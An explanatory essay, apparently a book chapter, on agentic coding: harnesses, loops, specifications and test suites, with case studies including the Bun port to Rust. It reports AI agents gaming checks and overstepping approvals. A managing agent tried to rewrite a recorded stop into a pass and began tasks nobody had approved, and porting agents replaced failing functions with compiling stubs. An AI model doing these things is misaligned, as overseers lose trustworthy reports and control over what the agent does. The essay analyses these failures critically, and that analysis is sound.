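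Rajasekaran compared the full harness with a single agent on one request, a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Editors appeared, but characters in the game did not respond to the controls |
| Full harness | 6 hours | $200 | The game was playable, with rough physics and a wall that blocked the level |

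The run with the harness cost 22 times as much as the $9 run, and it produced a program whose main feature worked. But this is the result of one request, and the person who judged it built the harness and works at the company that sells the model. It would have been fairer to compare the $200 run with a $9 run followed by a person typing "the characters don't move", but Anthropic doesn't report one.

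An earlier version of the harness wiped the context window between sessions, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as the window filled. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also removed the sprints, and the evaluator looked at the program only after each complete build. The planner stayed, because without it the generator built programs with fewer features.

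Rajasekaran tried this simpler version on a music production program. The run took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70, and the first build ran for over two hours without losing coherence. The evaluator then found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. After the second build, it found that the record button captured no sound. The evaluator's three inspections together cost $10.39, about 8% of the total.

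Anthropic's explanation is that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and these assumptions go out of date. The evaluator was worth using only for work near the limit of the model's ability. In the calculation above, a better model lowers *p*, so the same work needs fewer checks. Designers should therefore retest their step size with each new model.

### Automating the hand-over

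By mid-2026 some programmers had stopped typing most requests themselves. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said in an interview on 2 June, "My job is to write loops." Five days later, Osmani (2026) named the practice in *Loop Engineering* and defined it as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. The designer builds a system that finds work, starts agents, checks their results and decides what comes next.

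The idea grew out of a simple script that Geoffrey Huntley published in July 2025 as the "Ralph Wiggum" technique. The script repeatedly starts a new agent with the same written instructions, while files on disk record progress. Between March and May 2026, makers of coding agents added commands that repeat a request at intervals or keep an agent working until it meets a goal.

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, divides a loop into parts, which a nightly loop for the booking program can illustrate:

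- The *trigger* starts it, here at two every morning.
- The *goal* is that the whole test suite passes.
- In the *execution* phase, an agent works on whatever has failed.
- For *verification*, the harness runs the test suite again.
- The *stopping rule* ends the run in a named state: success, nothing to do, blocked, no longer making progress, or out of budget. Running out of budget never counts as success.
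- The *memory* is a file that records what earlier runs tried.

Macedo thinks a loop makes sense only if the result of one round changes what happens in the next; otherwise it is a scheduled task. Macedo also ranked the ways a loop can check its work, from highest to lowest, as a fixed test, written rules, delayed results from real use, another model's opinion and a person's approval. Of 50 published loops, 35 relied mainly on fixed tests or rules, 11 on a model's opinion and one on a person's approval. These figures describe only the loops' designs, as Macedo did not run the loops to see whether they worked.

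There is little evidence yet that loops help. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, reviewed the main writings on the subject and found large claims based on anecdotes and self-reports. One loop for repairing failed builds reportedly used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. In August 2026, Lulla and colleagues searched 36,487 open-source repositories and confirmed loops in 217, or 0.6%. Most of these loops reacted to events in the repository, usually by reviewing proposed changes. Loops that run on a programmer's own computer leave no trace in the repositories, so actual use must be higher.

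An agent run in a loop may do something different each time, while an ordinary scheduled command does the same thing. So it seems a little unfair that some programmers dismiss the whole idea as "a renamed cron job", cron being a decades-old program that runs commands on a schedule. But a loop still depends on the designer's judgment. The designer chooses the check once, in advance, and the loop applies it every night. If the club's test suite has no test for court closures, the agent can break that feature and the run will still end in "success".

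Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, likes loops for experiments and measurements but is uneasy about using them to write code that has to last. Osmani, in *Practical Loop Engineering*, recommends the most independent kind of loop for recurring, well-defined work, such as sorting bug reports or upgrading the outside software a program depends on.

### One long run or many short steps

Someone who checks an agent every ten minutes spends the day waiting and switching attention, and can't easily direct a second agent. Long runs avoid this. *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* describes an agent that worked for about an hour on a typing program for a child, checking it in a web browser several times before reporting back. Better models also keep making longer runs practical. Anthropic, for example, dropped its sprints. Rules about step size from 2025 are therefore probably too cautious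 now.

Short steps have two advantages that better models will not remove. First, people often find out what they want by trying what they have, and no model can look up a decision the club has never made. Second, short steps let designers follow how the program is changing. After a six-hour run, they have to review the whole result at once, and many will try a few buttons and accept it.

The results from Feng and colleagues favour short steps even for the best models, and on present evidence short steps seem the better default for a program someone has to maintain. Long runs make sense when the code will be thrown away, or when an independent check already exists and no important question is open, as with Hoyt's gift registry. A designer can use both in the same project, for example by letting an agent convert email templates all night after a careful trial, then working on the fee rules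 in fifteen-minute steps the next morning.

After a good week, a designer can easily lengthen the steps too soon. An agent that gets one step in ten wrong still completes ten in a row without an error about a third of the time.

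## What a specification can and cannot settle

During a long step the designer is not there to answer questions, so the agent has to work from what the designer wrote beforehand. Many programmers now write this text before the code, a practice they call *spec-driven development*. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in about 85,000 public GitHub repositories, although a single automated account had created nearly 14,000 of those repositories.

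### What makes a text a specification

A text counts as a specification only if someone can check the code against it. "A member can cancel a booking from a phone" qualifies because anyone can try it and see whether it works, unlike "Cancelling should feel easy."

Programmers often use the word more loosely. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, heard people use "spec" for any detailed prompt. Rickard, in *The Spec Layer*, separates the documents by the choices they narrow, and on that basis a specification differs from four other things:

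- A *prompt* asks for one piece of work in one session. It may include a specification, or it may only be "fix the cancel button".
- A *plan* sets out how the agent will change this particular code, and in what order.
- A *design document* records how the program works inside and why, such as a decision to store all times in UTC. Another program could meet the same specification with a different design.
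- A *test* runs the program on one case. Computer Things, a programming newsletter, counts a test as a specification only if it changes exactly when the requirements change. A test that late cancellation costs the full fee qualifies. A test that breaks when the agent renames a function does not.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 78% of specifications contain details of how to build the program, based on a language model's classification of 1,000 documents from 266 popular repositories. Three quarters of those specifications name particular classes, functions, files or library versions. Some of the 21 practitioners interviewed said they added such detail when they did not trust the agent with a task, or when it lacked information, such as how an internal system works. But these specifications go out of date whenever someone reorganises the code, even if the program behaves as before.

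### Written once, kept up or treated as the source

Böckeler distinguishes three ways of using a specification, and *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, uses the same three. In *spec-first* work, the designer writes a specification for one task and discards it afterwards. In *spec-anchored* work, the designer keeps it and updates it whenever the feature changes. In *spec-as-source* work, people edit only the specification, and an agent regenerates the code from it.

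Suppose the tennis club raises its limit from two future bookings to three. A spec-first designer asks for the change but leaves the number two in any earlier specification. A spec-anchored designer changes the number in the specification and has the agent bring the code into line. With spec-as-source, the designer changes the number in the specification and replaces the old code without reading it.

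Dropping the specification text keeps it from misleading anyone later, but a later agent then has to infer the club's rules from the code, where a rule and an accident look the same. If the text is kept, the text and code can stop matching. Agarwal and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In *implementation drift*, the agent departs from the specification while building, for example by allowing three bookings when the text allows two. In *spec decay*, the club later raises the limit to three and nobody updates the text. An automatic check can detect the mismatch in both cases, but only someone who knows what the club decided can tell whether the text or the code is wrong.

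Some of the practitioners interviewed kept a single specification up to date, some filed a new document for each change, and a few threw specifications away. In the repositories, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. That figure overstates how often specifications are neglected, because many of the files are records of finished changes, and moving a file to an archive folder hides its earlier history.

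A compiler gives the same result each time, but a language model may not. Enthusiasts for spec-as-source nonetheless compare it to compiling, and Shape of Code's *specification based programming* (2026) suggests that open-source projects could soon publish only a specification, much as they now publish source code and leave out the machine code. When Böckeler generated code several times from one specification with Tessl, a tool that was experimenting with this approach, the code differed, and she had to make the specification more and more specific to get more consistent results.

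### "Free cancellation up to 24 hours before play"

The tennis club's cancellation rule is eight words on a noticeboard. It has worked for years because the secretary settles odd cases by phone. A program needs an answer for every case in advance, and an agent might plausibly write this line of Python:

`fee = 0 if start - now >= timedelta(hours=24) else court_fee`

The member pays nothing if at least 24 hours remain, and the court fee otherwise. This looks right, but the line and the code around it also settle six questions the club has never discussed. The table gives two plausible pieces of code for each question, in shortened form.

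| Question | One reading | Another reading | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does exactly 24 hours count? | `start - now >= 24h` | `start - now > 24h` | Play at 10:00 on Saturday, cancelled at 10:00 on Friday |
| Real hours or clock time? | `start_utc - now_utc` | `start_local - now_local` | Play at 10:00 on the Sunday the clocks go forward, cancelled at 9:30 on Saturday |
| What happens after the deadline? | `refuse()` | `charge(fee); release(court)` | Any late cancellation |
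| Which start time counts if the booking has moved? | `booking.start` | `booking.original_start` | Play tomorrow, moved to next week, then cancelled |
| What about bookings made at short notice? | `charge(fee)` | `if age > 15min: charge(fee)` | Booked by mistake at noon for 18:00, cancelled at 12:05 |
| What if the club closes the court? | `cancel(booking)` | `cancel(booking, fee=0)` | Rain an hour before play |

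In the clock-change case, the member cancels 24 and a half hours ahead by the clock but only 23 and a half hours ahead in real time. This is easy to miss in Python because subtracting one time from another ignores the clock change when both are in the same local time zone. If the program has converted both times to UTC, the subtraction includes the change.

Six questions with two answers each allow 64 different programs, all compatible with the noticeboard. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of picking the club's preferred answer to each question, it would get all six right only 26% of the time.

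The designer takes the questions to the secretary and turns the answers into acceptance criteria:

1. A member who cancels at 10:00 on Friday pays nothing for a court at 10:00 on Saturday. A member who cancels at 10:01 pays the full fee.
2. The deadline is the same clock time on the previous day, even when the clocks change.
3. After the deadline, a member can still cancel. They pay the full fee, and other members can book the court at once.
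4. If a member moves a booking after its deadline, the old deadline still applies.
5. Any booking is free to cancel within 15 minutes of making it.
6. Nobody pays when the club closes a court.

An agent could have produced the questions, but the club had to answer them. Practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues valued agents for raising such questions. The list still has gaps, such as who pays when the coach falls ill.

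### The case for leaving the agent alone

Some programmers think a good specification can replace later supervision. Fred Hutch's *Spec-Driven Development with spec-kit* (2026), a post about building a bioinformatics program in a day, puts it this way: with a specification in place, "the agent can just execute without feedback". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The specification answers every question that matters.
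2. Its answers are the ones people want.
3. The agent builds what the specification describes.
4. So nobody needs to step in between approving the specification and receiving the program.

The strongest evidence for this comes from *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026), which describes a large change to a program of 717,725 lines in 3,648 files. No person reviewed the new code. The program is itself a coding agent that runs inside a code editor. Closing the panel that displayed a request used to stop the request. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue and the reopened panel to resume the live output with nothing lost or repeated. Much of the code relied on the panel staying open, and no existing test covered the new behaviour.

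The work went through four stages after an initial discussion of the request:

1. The agent wrote a specification that covered 110 files. Abenhaïm skimmed it.
2. In 14 rounds, new sessions of the agent audited the specification against the existing code. They made about 85 corrections and extended the scope to 160 files. The total is approximate because Abenhaïm had to estimate the count for five rounds. The last round found nothing, and Abenhaïm froze the 55-page text.
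3. The agent declined to make the whole change at once, then wrote the code in three stretches that took 2 hours 22 minutes. Another session fixed compilation errors and failing tests in under an hour.
4. In 17 rounds, new sessions audited the code against the frozen text and made 116 corrections. The last two rounds found nothing.

Abenhaïm ran the program only after this. The new behaviour worked first time, the existing tests still passed, and about thirty further sessions of use revealed no bugs. The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

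The result is impressive, but it is one case, and Abenhaïm's company makes and distributes the agent. Nobody attempted the same change with fewer audits or with ordinary code review, so it is unclear how much the 31 rounds contributed. The agent also worked under about 250,000 characters of standing instructions, which Abenhaïm had built up from its earlier failures. Abenhaïm published more than 1,500 pages of logs, but the code remains private.

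Stopping after two rounds without corrections is a sensible rule, but two such rounds are weak evidence that the code is free of faults, especially faults the model rarely notices. The number of corrections did not fall steadily. Rounds 12 to 14 made four each, round 15 made ten, and rounds 16 and 17 made none. Suppose one fault remains and each round has an independent chance *q* of finding it. The chance that two rounds both miss it is (1 − *q*)², which is 9% for a fault the model finds 70% of the time and 81% for one it finds 10% of the time. The actual rounds were not independent, since they used the same model and the same text, so the evidence is weaker still.

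The rule also can't reveal a mistake in the frozen specification, because code that met a wrong requirement would pass every audit. Abenhaïm stopped auditing the specification after one round that found nothing, and the finished change touched 29 more files than the specification had listed.

### Building what the text describes

The 116 corrections also bear on whether agents follow their specifications, because the first version of the code needed extensive repair even though the specification had gone through 14 audits. Böckeler saw a simpler failure with Spec Kit, GitHub's tool for spec-driven work. The agent's research notes described existing classes, but the agent later treated the notes as a request for new ones and created duplicates.

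Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSpec*, tried to prevent such departures by turning the agent's design into checks the agent can run. For each part of a new feature, the agent first traces a path through the code, from the user's action to the visible result. For a cancellation, the path might lead from the button to the deadline rule, then to the fee and the calendar. The agent then writes architecture checks, which confirm that each piece exists and connects to the next, and behaviour checks, which run the pieces and examine their outputs, edge cases and changes to stored data. The agent keeps editing until all the checks pass or its budget runs out.

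Wang and colleagues tested the method on FeatureBench, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing programs. Every agent in the table used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The RTADev agent writes its design in ordinary prose.

| Set of tasks | Tests passed, CodeSpec | Tests passed, RTADev | Tests passed, Claude Code | Tasks fully completed, CodeSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks | 70.7% | 65.3% | 59.8% | 9 |
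| 100 tasks | 55.0% | 49.7% | 47.0% | 17 |
| 200 tasks | 49.9% | 46.1% | 41.1% | 28 |

CodeSpec passed the most tests on every set, though on the smallest set its lead over RTADev was about the size of the statistical error. In the published results for the 100-task set, however, CodeSpec completed 17 tasks, while Mini-SWE-Agent, a much simpler agent, completed 24.

Runnable checks helped most on long jobs. On tasks with descriptions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, CodeSpec passed 71.8% of the tests, compared with 43.8% when the agent kept the same kind of design in prose. The difference was small for shorter descriptions. Each group is small because these comparisons divide a set of only 30 tasks. The full method cost about 18 cents a task on that set, twice as much as the version without specifications.

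CodeSpec therefore seems to help an agent stick to its own design. But the agent writes the checks itself, so if it misreads the request, code with the same mistake will pass them. Long descriptions did not guarantee complete work either. FeatureBench tasks average 4,800 words of instructions, yet the agent using CodeSpec fully completed only 14% of the 200. The best current models are stronger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and would presumably do better.

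### Whose intent the text records

An agent can follow a specification exactly and still build the wrong thing. The tennis club introduced its cancellation rule to keep courts in use, and under the third criterion a member who cancels late pays the full fee. But a member who has to pay anyway has no reason to cancel, so the court stays empty even though the software meets every acceptance criterion. After a few weeks the secretary may notice the empty courts and decide to refund half the fee if someone else takes the court.

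Somebody has to compare the specification with what people want, but often nobody does so closely. Agarwal and colleagues report from their interviews that agents drafted most of the specifications, and that most users read them only in part or asked other agents to review them. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three.

Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied a university course where this happened on a large scale. In one week, 18 pairs of students had to build and publish an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. They had to write a dated specification for each part before its code. The 18 repositories contained 277 specifications:

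- Agents committed 69% of them, and students declared only 1% as handwritten. The rest had no declared origin.
- One team's 17 specifications included 13 placeholders with a title and the words "Details will be added here".
- Students committed 14% of all specifications together with the code they were supposed to precede.
- Only 12% changed after work on the code had begun.
- Only 39% of the added lines of code came from commits that pointed to an existing specification.

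The request to write a specification could be as short as "you can write the spec". One team had no specifications until the last day, when it rewrote the project's history to add backdated ones. Three were dated before the repository existed.

Of the specifications from agents, 91% had acceptance criteria, compared with 73% of those with no declared origin. But only a third of the 33 students who answered a survey felt the specification was truly theirs, and fewer than half said they had noticed when the agent departed from it. One student recalled that while the tests kept passing, "there were still requirements of the specification that had not been implemented".

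The students had a deadline, a grade and a very large target for lines of code, and 39% had never written a specification for an agent. Professionals probably do better. Still, the study shows that people who are required to write a specification can produce the documents without doing the thinking they are supposed to record.

Some designers respond by adding formal approvals. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the records of a workflow they had designed and used themselves. The user must approve a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, in that order. At each stage, a separate reviewing agent checks the document against a fixed list of defects. Another agent then carries out the tasks and, for each one, may change only the files listed in that task.

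They studied nine jobs in seven projects, five of which produced books, research material or the paper itself instead of software. Five jobs finished. Review reports survive for four specifications, and in each case the first review found a defect serious enough to block the work. Common blocking defects were technical claims without evidence, acceptance criteria that depended on opinion, and user decisions that the specification had left out. The reviewer examined the four specifications a total of 37 times and found defects every time, but nobody checked how many were real. Abenhaïm's audits did reach zero findings, so the number of findings probably depends a lot on what the reviewer is looking for.

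The approvals were also not always enforced. An agent managed the whole process, and after each block of tasks it compared the changed files with the approved list. It flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, many of them caused by file-synchronisation software. The rules required it to stop work every time, but it did so in only four cases. In one case it recorded a stop, then ran a script to change the record to a pass, but the script edited the wrong line.

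In another case the managing agent asked whether to replace the figures in a book, took an unclear reply as consent and added four tasks to a list the authors had already approved. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The managing agent edited them and started the work within two minutes, and the authors later had it undone. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should enforce the stops and approvals, although they haven't tested this. They had no comparison case without the controls, and Claude Code did much of the analysis of its own logs.

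### When a complete text becomes a program

There is an old objection to requiring a specification to answer every question that matters. Gonzalez (2026) argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, on the blog Haskell for all, that code is precise because the work requires precision. A specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably must therefore resemble code, and writing it saves little effort.

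Gonzalez's example is Symphony, a program for managing coding agents. OpenAI published it with a specification from which anyone could supposedly rebuild it. The specification is already a sixth as long as the program, and it contains lists of database fields, the exact formula for the delay before a retry, and whole procedures in near-code. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, the new program still made no progress on a trivial task.

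One failed attempt from March 2026 is weak evidence of what current models can do. But the argument about precision doesn't depend on that attempt, because even a better model can't determine which of 64 cancellation rules the club prefers.

A specification can be precise about what matters and leave the rest open. MIT's course notes on software construction call such a specification *underdetermined*. For example, if the specification asks for any position where a value occurs, a function can correctly return the first or the last. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* gives queries in the database language SQL as a larger example. Such a query can be close to the shortest description of a correct answer, and if it doesn't specify an order, the database can return the results in any order.

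Code can't leave details open in this way. Northeastern University's *Implementations as Formal Specifications* points out that if a program served as its own specification, it would be correct by definition, however badly it worked. Every accidental feature would also become a requirement. The six cancellation criteria leave open how the program stores bookings and what colour the cancel button is. freeCodeCamp replies to Gonzalez that a specification isn't meant to replace code. The specification brings out decisions that the agent would otherwise make unseen.

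This seems to justify writing specifications, but it gives little support for leaving the agent alone afterwards. If a specification is short because it leaves choices open, someone has to judge that those choices don't matter, and they may be wrong. The club didn't know that clock changes mattered until someone asked. If the specification leaves nothing open, the designer has done most of the programming. The problem is worst with spec-as-source, as Rickard also notes, because regenerating the code can change anything the specification doesn't mention, including details that members rely on.

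Requirements also change as people see the program. In *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, Brooker (2026), who works at Amazon, which makes the specification tool Kiro, argues that the specification can keep changing throughout the project and that not everything has to be designed up front. This is more realistic, but someone then has to keep deciding what should change.

More specification also adds work. One team quoted by Agarwal and colleagues found that spec-driven work used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long as direct prompting, and the team couldn't prove that the code was better. Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug and got four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* argues that a moderate amount of specification has the lowest total cost for most work, with enough structure, examples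 and runnable checks that reviewers don't have to guess.

A reasonable way to find that middle is to ask how much trouble a wrong guess would cause. The designer and the secretary should decide together who pays for a late cancellation, because a mistake would take money from members. The agent can choose the wording of the confirmation message, because changing it takes a minute.

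## Test suites as the judge of finished work

Once the designer and the secretary have agreed who pays for a late cancellation, someone has to check that the program follows that decision, and check again after every later change. A test suite can do this every few minutes, all night, while a person might manage it a few times a day. This is the main reason some agents can now work for days without supervision.

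An agent working alone needs to know whether its last change was right and what to do next, and it can learn both from a failing test. Anthropic points out in its guide to porting programs between programming languages that a model can keep working against an objective check for days without a person judging quality, and that each failure becomes the next job in the queue. The work is finished when every test passes. Abenhaïm had no tests for the new behaviour and used 31 rounds of audits by the model instead.

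### Where the right answer comes from

The common kinds of test differ mainly in their oracle, the source of the right answer.

| Kind of test | How it tells right from wrong | Booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Example-based test | Someone writes down one input and the expected result | A member with two future bookings asks for a third, and the program refuses |
| Conformance suite | Many examples together check a shared standard | The calendar file the program exports passes the same public checks as other calendar programs' files |
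| Comparison with a reference program | A trusted program receives the same input | The new program and the club's old spreadsheet give the same fee for every booking last year |
| Property-based test | A rule must hold for all inputs, and a tool generates them | After any random series of bookings and cancellations, no court has two bookings at once |
| Fuzzing | A tool sends random or damaged input, often looking only for crashes | The program survives a million garbled booking requests |

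Example-based tests are easy to read, but they cover only the cases someone thought of. People outside the project choose the cases in a conformance suite, so the agent's misunderstandings can't affect them. Comparison with a reference program can test almost anything that program already does, but not new features, and it treats the program's mistakes as correct.

Property-based tests can check combinations of inputs that nobody listed, but the rule they check may be too easy to satisfy. For example, a program that refuses every booking never double-books a court. Programmers often use "fuzzing" for any test with random inputs. Fuzzing that looks only for crashes takes little effort because it requires no knowledge of the right answer, but it won't detect a wrong fee.

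Tests can also be faulty. Anthropic advises running the suite on the original program, where it should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, where it should fail. In the booking program, the designer could delete the line that enforces the two-booking limit and see whether any test fails. Doing this systematically with many small changes is called mutation testing.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

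Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes several related tools. Its command-line program has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's co-founder, used agents to translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. For much of the port, he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and runs Claude Code on it.

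Memory errors were the reason for the move. Zig programmers write their own instructions for freeing memory, and many of Bun's bugs came from freeing it too early, twice or never. The Rust compiler rejects much of the code that would cause such errors, and Rust frees most memory automatically. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought a small team would need a year to translate them. The existing test suite made an attempt by agents plausible. Because it was written in TypeScript, rather than Zig or Rust, it could check the old and new versions in the same way.

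Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Agents then went through the program's data structures to work out how long each piece of memory had to last, and recorded the answers in a second file for the translating agents to follow.

The first trial covered three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. According to Anthropic's guide, Sumner also compared translations made under the porting guide with those of an agent told to write like a senior Rust engineer. The comparison exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole program.

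The full run went wrong within about two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the repository, and some ran version-control commands that set aside or erased the others' work. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands and later divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents on each. At their peak, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of this code worked yet.

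The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which became the work queue. A script sorted them by the part of the program they came from, and the agents worked through the lists in the same groups of four, with one agent to fix the errors, two to review the fixes and one to apply the changes. Some agents, told to make everything compile, replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but don't do the function's job. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the stubs stopped appearing a few hours later.

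Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. All the tests passed on Linux a day and a half later, and on all six combinations of operating system and processor by 14 May. The suite made about 1.39 million checks on one Linux system. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried a number of commands by hand, and merged just over a million new lines into the main version. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

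The model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that doing the same work by hand would take three engineers one year. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when he saw a recurring fault, and he rarely fixed the code itself.

After the merge, the team found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, both have a check that stops the program if a condition is false. In Zig, the code inside Bun's check always runs, but Rust's version removes the check and any code inside it from the released program. One of these checks contained the step that registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked on the developers' machines and sometimes failed for users. In another case, an agent left in a placeholder of 64 where the old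 code had 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files. The Bun team later released the port to everyone as version 1.4.

### Kelley's objection to the test evidence

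In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in Bun's Zig version should be enough to justify accepting a million lines of unreviewed Rust. He thinks that projects get rid of bugs mainly by putting in the time to find them, and that Bun had not put in that time.

By Sumner's count, the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that remain in the last Zig version, so the old test suite evidently had not prevented them. But a port needs less from its tests than a new program does. The tests have to show that the new version behaves like the old one, faults included. The compiler prevents many memory errors, though its memory checks are weaker in the blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 4% of the Rust code. The tests were therefore only part of the evidence, but neither they nor the compiler caught the 19 regressions.

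Calling the code "unreviewed" is partly right, because no person read all of it. But two agents reviewed each change, and Sumner compared much of the code with the Zig original by hand.

The two sides also disagree about whether Bun was fuzzed before the rewrite. Sumner writes that its functions were being fuzzed around the clock. Kelley says that Bun's team told the Zig developers in calls that it was fuzzing nothing. This matters because the team added new fuzzing after the port, so some of the improvement in reliability could come from better testing rather than from Rust. Bun's team does not seem to have answered Kelley in public. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defended the team and praised the porting guide, the three-file trial and the reviewing agents. That is a good answer to a charge of carelessness, but it doesn't explain what the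 tests had missed.

Neither Kelley nor Sumner is neutral. Kelley's relations with Bun had broken down before the port, and Sumner's employer sells the model that did the port.

### When another program serves as the oracle

Few projects have a test suite like Bun's, but a working old version can take its place. Mike Krieger of Anthropic used agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude wrote a small script that ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions, and Krieger treated any difference as a bug. He threw away the first two complete translations and improved the rules after each. Claude then designed a wider set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, which revealed small faults that the seven scenarios had missed. Anthropic's guide presents both ports as successes and describes no failures, so readers can't tell from it how often the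 method works.

A reference program can also help with something completely new. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. A compiler turns source code into instructions the processor can run. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000.

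The harness was simple. Each agent had its own copy of the repository, claimed a task by creating a text file, worked on it, shared the result and began again in a new session. No agent was in charge. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, because a faulty test would lead the agents to solve the wrong problem. Long test output would have filled the context window, so the harness printed a few lines and stored the rest in a file. Agents also spent hours running tests when left alone, so Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them.

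The 16 agents could split up hundreds of separate tests, but compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is one huge task that either works or fails. When they worked on it, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini used GCC, a compiler that programmers have relied on for decades, to let different agents work on different bugs in the new compiler. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the test recompiled some of the selected files with GCC and tried again, to narrow down which file was faulty. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair, so finding them required a further search over pairs.

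The finished compiler built a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who started the widely used compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed it for Modular. He called it "a competent textbook implementation" and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

Then progress stalled. New features and fixes often broke old ones, even after Carlini added stricter checks before each change could go in. The agents never got the compiler to produce small enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Its output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so the compiler passes this part to GCC. The programs it compiles also run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. The agents used a model from early 2026, and the best current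 models would probably get further.

Carlini came away uneasy about how easy it is to see tests pass and assume that the job is finished.

### Behaviour that nobody tested

A program can pass every test and still contain many faults. Suppose the first version of the booking program contains 100 faults. The tests run the code that contains 90 of them and detect 80% of those, or 72. They miss the other 18 because, for example, a test checks that a cancellation goes through but not what it costs. After the agent repairs the 72 detected faults, every test passes, but 28 faults remain, including 10 in code that the tests never run.

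If a program starts with *N* faults, and the tests reach a share *a* of them and detect a share *b* of those they reach, then *N*(1 − *ab*) faults remain undetected.

| Faults the tests reach | Share of those they detect | Faults left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 44 |
| 90% | 80% | 28 |
| 90% | 100% | 10 |
| 99% | 95% | 6 |

The formula does not include the number of tests. A thousand more tests of the two-booking limit would hardly reduce the 28, since they would cover almost nothing new. Running the suite again doesn't help either, because it can't detect the surviving faults. The calculation optimistically assumes that the agent's repairs add no new faults.

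The two-booking limit that stopped the secretary from closing courts is a fault of this kind, and so is Bun's filename limit. A suite can also leave a whole quality of the program untested, such as how well its code is organised.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

When the agent also writes the tests, they can contain the same misunderstanding of the requirements as its code. If the secretary has decided that a junior member's bookings count towards a parent's limit, but the agent assumes they never do, its test will pass even though the code is wrong.

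In *agentic testing*, Luu found many cases in September 2026 where agents' own tests missed errors in their code. Luu asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for the compression format Zstandard from its published description, then judged the results with tests the agents could not see. The format requires the program to write some data in reverse order, and agents often forgot to do this. Many had a test for it, but chose an input that reads the same in both directions, so the faulty code passed.

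The experiment compared 30 sets of instructions, with 160 runs of each. Most of them named a testing method or tool and told the agent to use it. This barely helped, and agents with no instructions about testing did better than average. Agents told to use a method generally wrote their usual tests under its name:

- Of the agents told to compare two implementations, none wrote two complete ones. Where such a comparison might have caught a bug, they wrote the same code twice, with the same mistake in both.
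- With QuickCheck, a well-known tool for property-based tests, 63 of 160 agents checked only one property.
- Agents told to write tests before code produced twice as many tests and did worse than average.
- Agents told to audit their finished code often repeated the original mistake in the audit.

A short list of instructions that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored best. In it, Luu asked the agent to think first about how someone might misread the requirements, then choose a test whose result would differ between the correct reading and the misreading. For the junior members, such a test would use a parent with one booking and a child with one, because a family with no bookings passes under either rule. Luu doesn't put much weight on the exact ranking. The agents also mostly didn't follow another instruction on the list, to work out the answer again in a new session.

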